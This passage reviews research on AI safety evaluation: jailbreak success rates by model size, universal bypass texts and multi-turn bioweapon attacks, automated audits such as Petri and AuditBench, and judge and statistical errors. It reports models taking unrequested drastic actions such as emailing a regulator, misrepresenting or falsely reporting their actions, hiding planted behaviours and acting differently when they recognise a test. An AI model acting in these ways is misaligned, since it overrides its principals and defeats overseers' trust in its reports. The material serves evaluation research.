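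The leaderboard's comparison of model versions also suggests that the developer matters a great deal. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two robust models. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3. However, FAR.AI tested only flagship models, so its data don't include both a small and a large model from the same developer.

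### Open-weight models without classifiers

The leaderboard covers only closed models. FAR.AI separately tested some open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that one short text, used unchanged for every request, raised the rate to as much as 99.4%. An attacker who has this text therefore does not need to search for an attack.

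This result is unusually informative about size because Moonshot has indicated roughly how large the model is. According to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a "3-trillion-parameter-class" model, which would make it roughly seven times the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model. A very large model can therefore refuse almost every plain request and still have almost no resistance to a simple attack. One model cannot establish a trend, but this one shows that size alone does not make a model robust.

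A company that hosts a model can add a classifier or restrict what customers may send once it learns of such an attack. It cannot do this for weights that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, points out that the same attack can keep working on released weights indefinitely.

The way testers run open-weight models also affects comparisons with closed ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations, one of which applies common adversarial techniques. The company tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces, with any safeguards they include, but runs open-weight models locally without classifiers. This realistically reflects what an attacker can do, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave the classifiers out. But an open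 model may score lower than a closed one because of the missing classifiers rather than the model itself.

The index is also a poor measure of jailbreak resistance on its own. It is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on the first. Counting harmless requests stops a model from coming first by refusing everything. However, a model that resists attacks well but refuses many harmless requests could get the same score as one that is easier to attack but answers more harmless requests.

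With open weights, testers can in principle isolate a classifier's effect by running the same model with and without it. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, came close to this with an earlier Kimi model. One set of tests used the developer's own service with its filter on, and the other used the official weights on another company's servers without that filter. But the model reasoned before answering only in the first set, so a difference between the two could come from the filter or from the reasoning. Reasoning alone changed attack success considerably in experiments by Zaremba and colleagues.

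Weak safeguards also allow less harm when the model is less capable. An evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits. In the same evaluation, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5.

### Small and large models from one developer

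For closed models, the nearest public substitute for a comparison of sizes is a comparison between a developer's small and large products. Public competitions sometimes include both. In a 2025 competition run by the security company Gray Swan, people tried to make AI agents break their rules, either directly or through material that the agents read. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* lists these results for Anthropic's models:

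| Model | Chats | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93,069 | 2,281 | 2.45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99,401 | 1,838 | 1.85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120,639 | 1,942 | 1.61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking first | 112,513 | 1,636 | 1.45% |

Anthropic sells Haiku as its small model and Sonnet as a larger one, but it doesn't disclose the size of either. Attacks on Sonnet succeeded about a quarter less often, a difference of 0.60 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.73, assuming the chats are independent). The real uncertainty is greater because one person may have used the same trick in many chats.

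Even if the difference is real, size may not be the cause, since Anthropic could have trained the two models differently. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet think before it answered also lowered the rate by 0.16 percentage points, about a quarter of the gap between Haiku and Sonnet, with no change in size. OpenAI's reasoning models showed no similar advantage. The rates were 2.55% for o1 and 2.45% for o3, compared with 2.42% for GPT-4o and 2.58% for GPT-4.5, which answer directly.

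Davies also presents data from a competition that the UK institute ran with Gray Swan, probably the same one, and compares each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust, but GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097, according to the summary of the talk). The capability-gap forecast implies a clearer trend when the attackers are people, though large differences in safety training could be hiding a real effect of capability. Davies thinks companies' targeted work on safeguards has so far mattered much more than how capable their models are.

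More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 54 models in its tests of chemical and biological safeguards. The company uses single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. It keeps the test prompts private so that developers cannot train on them. These are the results for three models from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
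|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Astra and Sol belong to the same generation, and Gray Swan's reports on them have the same date. OpenAI does not disclose which has more parameters, so comparing them doesn't show whether size helps. Astra did better than Sol by less than one point on both tests. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had rates about two to four times as high as theirs.

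Success rates varied much more between models in Gray Swan's November competition. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. The rate was 0.3% for the most robust model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% for the least robust, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, had any success, so the average rate is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker could do.

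These data include two pairs of models. The larger model is slightly more robust in one pair, but which model is larger in the other pair is unknown. Robustness differs more between developers than within either pair.

### Classifiers, account rules and changes after release

Even if developers disclosed the size of every model, tests of finished products would not isolate the effect of size. Suppose a developer's small and large models are equally easy to jailbreak, but the developer puts a strong classifier only on the large one because it could do more harm if misused. A test through the public interface would then make the large model look safer. If the models did differ in how easy they were to jailbreak, putting the same strong classifier on both could hide the difference by blocking most attacks on either one.

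A safeguard system can also change while the product's name stays the same. The nonprofit SecureBio regularly sends 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, to models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most models' results barely changed between October 6 and November 5, 2026, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. These prompts contain no jailbreaks, and the chart doesn't show whether Anthropic changed the model, a classifier or something else. Still, a change that large within weeks makes it risky to compare attack success rates measured months apart, such as those for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

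Account rules are even harder to test. FAR.AI observes that an attacker who tries several models may attract enough attention that a company's security staff intervene. Researchers who can send tens of thousands of harmful requests through one interface have evidently not been stopped in this way. Their studies may therefore overstate the success rate of an ordinary customer who would lose the account after a few dozen attempts, although a determined attacker could open new accounts.

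Covert tests on ordinary consumer products come closer to real conditions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran such tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO obtained a feasible plan for a physical attack from each product in under 12 hours. GAO randomly assigned each product to one of two scenarios and published the results under letters instead of names. The tests therefore show that people could get past all four complete systems, but they do not provide success rates or a basis for ranking the companies.

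Attacks spread over several turns of conversation also appear to remain effective. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. This does not contradict FAR.AI's results of zero for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because FAR.AI's attacks did not adapt to the replies and had to work across a whole area of harm.

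To measure the effect of size in products like these, a developer would have to attack small and large models of one generation with the classifiers off, and publish their parameter counts. Kurakin and colleagues tested several Gemini models with the safeguards off, but Google does not disclose their sizes.

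## Automated searches for misaligned behaviour

A search for misaligned behaviour uses the same loop as a jailbreak, except that the prompt must not ask for that behaviour. This creates two difficulties. First, a model may encourage self-harm, for example, only once in thousands of replies, so almost every prompt scores zero and the scores are little help in choosing between prompts. Second, a search that rewards only results tends to settle on prompts that tell the model to misbehave.

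### Training a model to write the prompts

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, the investigator, to propose prompts meant to elicit any behaviour described in words. PAIR starts a new search for every goal, whereas the investigator does most of its searching during training. Both the investigator and its main target were versions of Llama-3.1 8B.

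The description takes the form of a rubric: a question about the target's reply, and the answer the researchers are looking for. The question might be whether the reply supports the myth that the colour red angers bulls, and the wanted answer would be yes. A verifier model reads the reply, and the score is

log P(wanted answer | question, reply).

Training then has four steps:

1. The researchers send ordinary prompts to the target and record the replies. The investigator learns to work backwards, predicting the prompt from the reply.
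2. A second model, first trained on replies from the target, learns to write replies that the verifier scores highly.
3. The investigator proposes several prompts for each of those replies. Further training favours the prompts that make the target more likely to give that reply.
4. The researchers repeat the third step several times, with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

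The penalty is there because the third step tends to collapse into one trick, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence. With it, the reward becomes

log P(reply | prompt) − λ × log P(prompt | reply),

where the first probability comes from the target, the second comes from the earlier investigators, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A prompt that earlier investigators wrote often earns less, so each round has to look for something new.

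The first two steps need only text from the target. The third and fourth steps, and the final selection from a ranking of 25 candidate prompts, need its token probabilities. The method is therefore grey-box, although the finished prompts can transfer to other models.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 3,600 false claims and on 3,804 descriptions of disordered behaviour from a psychiatric manual. The baselines were earlier stages of the same method. The table shows how often at least one of 25 prompts succeeded.

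| Training | False claims | Disordered behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Working backwards only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| With one round of preference training | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| Full method | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Most of the success came from the first step and the 25 tries, while the later rounds mainly added variety. The verifier was the same 8-billion-parameter model as the target, and its scoring seems to have been lenient. In one listed success, the investigator wrote as someone bitten by a vampire, and the target described the transformation that would follow. The verifier counted this as support for a false belief, but the target may just have been joining in a story.

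The same approach works for jailbreaks. It succeeded on all 50 harmful requests against Llama-3.1 8B, and the resulting prompts succeeded on 26% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That figure fell to zero when the first step used synthetic conversations instead of real user chats. Real chats can contain jailbreaks that people wrote, and the investigator had probably learned some of its most effective techniques from them.

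### Petri

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses a general-purpose model in place of a specially trained investigator. A person writes a seed instruction that describes a situation to test. This model, the auditor, then writes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages and the results of any tools the target model tries to use. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other unwanted conduct. The auditor needs no access to the target's internals, but it controls much more of the conversation than a chatbot's customer would.

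Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, took over development of Petri in May 2026, when version 3.0 came out (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). According to Anthropic, this version lets users adjust the auditor and the target separately, and connects Petri to Bloom, a tool that measures one chosen behaviour in depth. Some of what these tools measure is not elicitation in the strict sense, since one of the four behaviours in Anthropic's first Bloom benchmarks was "instructed long-horizon sabotage", which the prompt openly requests.

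Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares how models behave in automated audits. Two auditor models each ran 181 seeds on every target, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It repeatedly took actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when the auditor asked about them. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. The scores are useful mainly for ranking models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds give a model the chance to misbehave.

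### Rare replies to ordinary prompts

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, looks for harmful replies to single messages that a real user might send. In an earlier project, which it summarises on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, it used reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts. It guided their search with a lower bound on how often the target model shows a behaviour. The agents found models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

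Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues searched six open-weight models for *WeirdChat* (2026) and catalogued over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour. They used a white-box method that evolves prompts towards a behaviour and a black-box method that generates and tests many prompts. When a seriously ill user asked how to relieve the burden on his family, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told him to end his life and gave a crisis line in the same reply. Another model made a sexual advance to a user who had asked about cleaning kitchen tiles.

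A search this large is likely to exploit any weakness in its judge. For example, an early self-harm rubric counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore had people label transcripts over several rounds and revised each rubric until the judge's verdicts matched the human labels. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models under test.

The researchers then sampled many new replies to each kind of prompt to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others in almost all of them. These rates apply only to prompts the search had selected, so they do not measure how often users encounter the behaviour.

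### Looking for planted behaviours

Researchers who audit an ordinary model don't know what there is to find, so they can't tell how much they missed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) solved this by planting the behaviours themselves. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or praising the work of Anthropic's researchers but not other people's. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods.

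The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator did 16 runs on every model with each set of tools.

| Tools | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Text replies | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri audits | Text replies | 30.9% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | Control over how the reply begins | 51.6% |
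| Chat and simulated user messages, with a helper model | Control over the chat format | 53.2% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a helper model | Control over the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat and honesty steering | Internal states | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues classify all the tools except those in the last row as black-box, but only those in the first two rows are query-only. The other black-box tools need an interface that lets the tester write the start of the model's reply or send text outside the usual chat format.

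Averaged over all 56 models, five of the tools that read or change internal states did about as well as chat alone. They raised success by an average of 6.7 percentage points on the models that were easiest to audit, made almost no difference on a second group, and lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the other two. Honesty steering, which adjusts the target's internal activity to make it more honest, did worst because the models often confessed to faults they did not have. But some tools were very useful in particular cases. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, while a tool that describes internal activity in words succeeded in 14.

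The three best results all depended on a helper model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. Without it, the same forms of access did no better than chat. However, the study did not test a helper that wrote ordinary chat messages, so a query-only investigator might also get some of the gain.

The gain also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Raw text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, but, judging by its overall rate, averaged about 31% on models trained on conversations. Models trained on documents probably reproduce parts of them when they continue raw text. If a behaviour arose by accident in ordinary training, the model would have no such documents to reproduce.

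AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has something to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also tested two benign models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither benign one. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

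### Whether the scenario creates the behaviour

The main objection to these searches is that a contrived enough scenario may itself cause the behaviour the search finds. If an auditor invents a corrupt company, gives the target model proof of a crime and removes everyone it could ask for advice, a drastic response may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

One reply is to make the scenario more realistic and check whether the behaviour persists. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) made scenarios more realistic by having a copy of the target criticise each of the auditor's moves before the target saw it. The auditor then revised the move, and the copy chose the version that looked most like real use. They measured realism by showing the target an audit and a real conversation and asking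 which was more realistic. A target that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

| Target | Audit chosen as more realistic: before | After | Change in misconduct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Up |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Up |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Down |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Up |

The objection was largely right for GPT-5.5. Much of its misconduct in the original audits was drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps in scenarios that combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to turn to. The realistic audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns within the conversation instead.

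Contrived scenarios had hidden some misconduct by the Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but often went along with harm that was part of routine work, even after it had identified the problem in its reasoning. In long tasks, Opus 4.8 sometimes reported actions it had not performed. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

Another approach is to change one feature of a scenario at a time. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how 12 such features affect a model's tendency to take unauthorised actions. They also guarded against circular analysis, which occurs when researchers choose a scenario because it produced the behaviour and then count the same runs as evidence. Any automated search carries this risk, and a simple way to reduce it is to take fresh samples, as Chowdhury and colleagues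 did.

Using ordinary-looking prompts partly addresses the objection because they involve no elaborate scenario, but a search may still find a wording that no user would send. In its work on abstractive red-teaming, Anthropic therefore searches for whole categories of natural requests that lead to bad replies.

How much a finding matters depends on how often the prompts that trigger the behaviour occur in real use. If one conversation in a million contains a given kind of prompt, and 1% of the replies to it are harmful, there will be ten harmful replies in every billion conversations. Tests can measure the 1%, but data on real use is needed to know how often the prompt occurs. Anthropic found that the risk from the worst queries in a sample follows a power law as the sample grows, so a small test can forecast problems at a much larger scale. The test queries still have to resemble what users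 send.

### Models that recognise a test

Realism also matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, an earlier study found that some models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 17% to 21% of audits. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible moves, and Anthropic revised the seeds. These changes reduced voiced suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

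Unprompted drastic actions also became less common in several models, but Anthropic does not attribute this to better models. The revised scenarios placed the opportunity to misbehave later and surrounded it with routine material. Some targets missed it, so a low misconduct score can mean that a model was not really tested.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested Dish, the Petri add-on that runs a target inside the real software used for coding agents. On coding scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit as more realistic 21% of the time with Dish and 9% without it, but voiced suspicion stayed about the same. The researchers also ran longer audits with many branches that used a similar amount of computation. The worst branch showed more misconduct than the realistic audits did, but it was also much easier to recognise as a test.

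None of these methods can detect suspicion that a model does not voice. The rate of voiced suspicion is a lower bound on how often a model suspects it is being audited, and its ability to identify an audit when asked is probably closer to an upper bound. In another auditing study, Anthropic chose its main examples from transcripts in which the model voiced no suspicion, but said this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of suspicion.

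### Differences between small and large models

The evidence is too limited to establish a trend with model size. AuditBench's main results cover only one model size. Li and colleagues' jailbreak prompts succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama-3.1 8B and 98% to Llama-3.3 70B, but the investigator had trained only against the smaller model.

The largest comparison is in *Propensity Inference*, which reports unauthorised behaviour in three Claude 4.5 models. Anthropic sells Haiku as the smallest and Opus as the largest. The models were tested in different mixes of environments, so the second row of the table weights the eleven environments equally.

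| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 22.5% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Average across environments | 19.8% | 9.4% | 1.8% |

The order is the same in both rows, but Sonnet had a higher rate than Haiku in five of the eleven environments. The researchers warn that confusion about the task explains some cases, and a less capable model may well be confused more often.

More capable models may also be better at recognising tests. In a separate experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 chose the audit as more realistic in 66% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 12% and Opus 4.7 in 3%. Rates of voiced suspicion did not follow the same order, at 24% for Haiku, 13% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. The three models belong to different generations, and each judged its own audits.

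If larger models recognise tests more easily, their lower rates of misconduct could be partly because they behave better when they think they are being tested. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made the audits more realistic, the misconduct score rose from 23% to 36% for Haiku and from 10% to 18% for Sonnet, but only from 14% to 16% for Opus, a change within the margin of error. Opus could have had less misconduct to hide, but the improved audits may not have been realistic enough to show whether this is true, since Opus still picked out the real conversation 89% of the time.

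## What attack success rates can and cannot show about robustness

An attack's measured success can depend almost entirely on how researchers judge the replies. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 harmful requests per model, and judged the replies in three ways. One attack translates each request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translates the replies back into English. It had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model had to find the reply specific and convincing.

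Vicuna's replies account for much of this gap. In 31 of 50 cases, the final reply only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker.

The third judge, a classifier trained on people's preferences between replies, gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%. It was more lenient than the language model on this attack but stricter on one that wraps the request in layers of fiction, where it counted no successes and the language model counted 37.3%. No fixed rule can therefore convert one judge's rates into another's.

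A fault that affects small and large models equally may leave the comparison between them intact, but a fault that affects one more than the other can create a false trend with size or hide a real one.

### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as a success, what goals attackers have and what resources they can use. They argue that comparing two rates is meaningful only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the measured rates estimate them accurately. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares survival after two years on one treatment with survival after three years on another. The figures would not be comparable even if enrolling more patients made both more precise.

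Studies often break the first condition by allowing attacks different numbers of tries. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals, and the layers-of-fiction attack succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could use up to 25 replies from five separate searches, while the fiction attack got one. When each could use up to five replies, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the fiction attack's rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

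Attack success rates can show a false size trend if researchers fix the cost of an attack instead of the number of tries. Suppose each independent try has a 2% chance of success on both a small and a large model, but a try on the large model costs ten times as much. A budget that pays for 90 tries on the small model pays for 9 on the large one. The expected success rates are then 84% and 17%, although the two models are equally easy to attack.

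Repeated tries may also account for much of a jailbreak's apparent benefit. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one apparent success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate.

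Many of those 160 requests were not very harmful either. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. If larger models are better at recognising harmless requests, they will answer more of them and so look weaker on a test with a poor list of goals.

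### Replies that neither refuse nor help

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) compared automated judges with people. Five people rated each of 1,361 replies to jailbreak prompts, and the researchers rescaled the median rating to run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). An automated judge that searched for refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.48 on average. On GPT-3.5, its ranking of the jailbreaks was negatively correlated with the human ranking (−0.39).

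Their own method, StrongREJECT, was off by only about 0.01 on average, as was the classifier from HarmBench. StrongREJECT has a language model answer three questions about each reply and combines the answers as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A willing but vague reply rated 0.25 on both of those gets a final score of 0.25, and an incoherent reply gets about 0.

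This is a reasonable measure of how much help an attacker gets. But a low score can mean either that the model refused or that it tried to help and failed, and jailbreaks often make answers worse. The distinction matters when comparing models of different sizes because small models fail more often. In an invented example, two models each give 100 replies, and both comply with half of the requests to which they reply coherently.

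| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 35 | 49 |
| Incoherent replies | 30 | 2 |
| Harmful help | 35 | 49 |
| Success rate if incoherent replies count as successes | 65% | 51% |
| Success rate if incoherent replies count as failures | 35% | 49% |
| Success rate among coherent replies only | 50% | 50% |

The small model looks 14 points less safe than the large one if researchers count incoherent replies as successful attacks, 14 points safer if they count them as failures, and equally safe if they exclude them. An attacker who wants useful answers cares about the rate that counts incoherent replies as failures, while a researcher who studies the willingness to refuse needs the rate that excludes them.

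*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) reports measurements for twelve models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests both in plain form and inside published jailbreak templates. Some replies were neither a clear refusal nor clear help, and in the Qwen2.5 family such replies were much rarer in larger models.

| Qwen2.5 model | Success rate with templates | Unclear replies | Success rate if every unclear reply was a false success |
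|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 70.8% | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| 7B | 51.2% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| 72B | 12.6% | 1.4% | 11.2% |

The last column follows a stress test by Pal, which makes the worst-case assumption about how the judge treated unclear replies. Under that assumption, the 20-point difference between the 0.5B and 7B models shrinks to less than one point, so the judge's treatment of unclear replies could explain all of it. The drop between 7B and 72B remains. The number of unclear replies the judge actually counted as successes is unknown. At 0.5B, the shares of successes and unclear replies add up to 101.9%, so at least 1.9% of replies were in both groups, but the overlap could be as high as 31.1%.

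Even the drop at 72B may not be an effect of size. Pal ran the models below 8B locally, with weights compressed to four bits, and reached the larger ones through commercial services that used different sampling settings. Pal acknowledges that running one model both ways would have shown how much these differences mattered, and also notes that HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within model families from 7B to 70B.

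### Judges that make more mistakes on some models

A judge can mislead even when every reply is coherent. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the effect with a formula,

expected measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

Suppose attacks on two models both truly succeed half the time. On the first model, the judge detects 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes. On the second, it detects 90% and wrongly counts 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Researchers who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect that its errors caused the difference.

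The automated judge in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* missed 16.4% of hazardous replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. With those error rates, a model that never gave a hazardous reply would still have a measured attack success rate of about 38%, and a true difference of 20 points between two models would be measured as about 9 points. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference scored by the same judge, which should cancel some of the error. MLCommons warns that the error may not cancel evenly, because it can vary between attacks, hazards and systems.

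Some evidence suggests that the judge's error varies with model size. A person rechecked a tenth of Pal's replies, and agreement with the judge (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.71 on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model to 0.91 on the 72B model. Across all twelve models, agreement was lowest where attack success was highest. This means the small models' rates are less reliable, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

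Judges can also favour one model over another of the same size. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared common judges on four models, all derived from Mistral 7B, and found large biases that depended on the model. It recommends reporting results from several judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language-model judges become unreliable when the attack, the target model or the type of request changes. A judge validated on one model may therefore do badly on another.

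Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, made the most direct comparison of judges across target sizes. They attacked Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and scored the replies with two versions of Llama Guard, with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The larger judge counted fewer successes, and the gap between the judges grew with the size of the target, reaching 20 percentage points at 70B. Switching to the larger judge could therefore make the 70B model look considerably more robust relative to the smaller ones. Without human labels for the same replies, we can't tell which judge shows the trend more accurately.

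Failures misjudged as successes matter most when the measured success rate is low. In Pal's test, 1.8% of plain requests to the 72B model were judged successful. If the judge detected 90% of real successes and counted 1% of failures as successes, more than half of those measured successes would be false.

Percentage-point increases can exaggerate how much more a jailbreak weakens small models than large ones, because a model that starts near zero needs a large increase in its odds before its success rate rises by many points. Templates raised the success rate by 59 percentage points on the 0.5B model and 10.8 on the 72B model. Pal also compared the odds, the number of successes per failure, which templates multiplied by about 18 on the 0.5B model and 8 on the 72B model. After a correction for the assumed judge errors, the average increase in odds was about thirteenfold for both the small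 and the large models in the study. Attacks still succeeded much less often on the large models, but the templates may have multiplied their odds by just as much.

### Chance in the attack, the judge and the training

Repeating the same evaluation can give a different success rate. Monteuuis and colleagues tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, and counted a prompt as successful only if the judge rated the reply harmful in all ten separate evaluations. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single evaluation; PAIR's fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they turned off the judge's randomness, so it came from random variation in the judge's verdicts.

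Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single evaluation inflates success rates. That is probably true for borderline replies, but some of the drop under the ten-verdict rule could be real successes that the rule rejects. If a judge has a 95% chance of detecting a harmful reply each time, independently, all ten verdicts will agree on only about 60% of harmful replies. A judge with no randomness gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict may be wrong.

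Success rates also vary with the attack's random seed, by up to 50 points for Best-of-N with the larger judge. The paper attributes part of this variation to having only ten test prompts, although its appendix calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts. With ten prompts and five runs of each, the margin of error around a rate of 50% would be at least 14 points either way. The 20-point gap between the judges on the 70B model is therefore suggestive at best.

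Training is also partly random, and most size comparisons ignore this. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied 150 models, all with 1 billion parameters. The models came from 25 mixtures of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs on each mixture. Each pretrained model was then safety-trained twice, separately, with only the order of the examples changed. The data mixture explained 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked, the pretraining run explained 32%, and the order of the safety examples explained the other 19%.

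About half of the variance in this experiment therefore came from chance events in training. Developers normally release one model per size, so a difference in attack success rate between a 7B and a 70B model includes the effects of chance in both training runs. The shares of variance do not show how many percentage points these effects amount to, though, and they may be smaller for larger models.

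Chance has an even stronger effect on which jailbreaks work. After a new pretraining run, the best of 91 templates was still the best in 27% of comparisons, compared with 67% when only the safety training was repeated. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 7% less often on another model trained on the same data. If researchers develop prompts on a small model and test them on a large one, the large model may look slightly safer just because it is a different model.

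### What failures can show

A single success proves that a weakness exists, provided someone has read the reply and confirmed that it gives the forbidden help. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism because finding examples does not require estimating a rate.

Failures are weaker evidence because the next attempt might succeed. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the largest p that would still produce n failures at least 5% of the time satisfies

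(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives this limit for clinical trials. The limit is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples of more than 30. With no success in 1,000 attempts, the exact limit is 0.299% and the rule gives 0.3%.

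An attacker can keep trying, though. If the true success rate were 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

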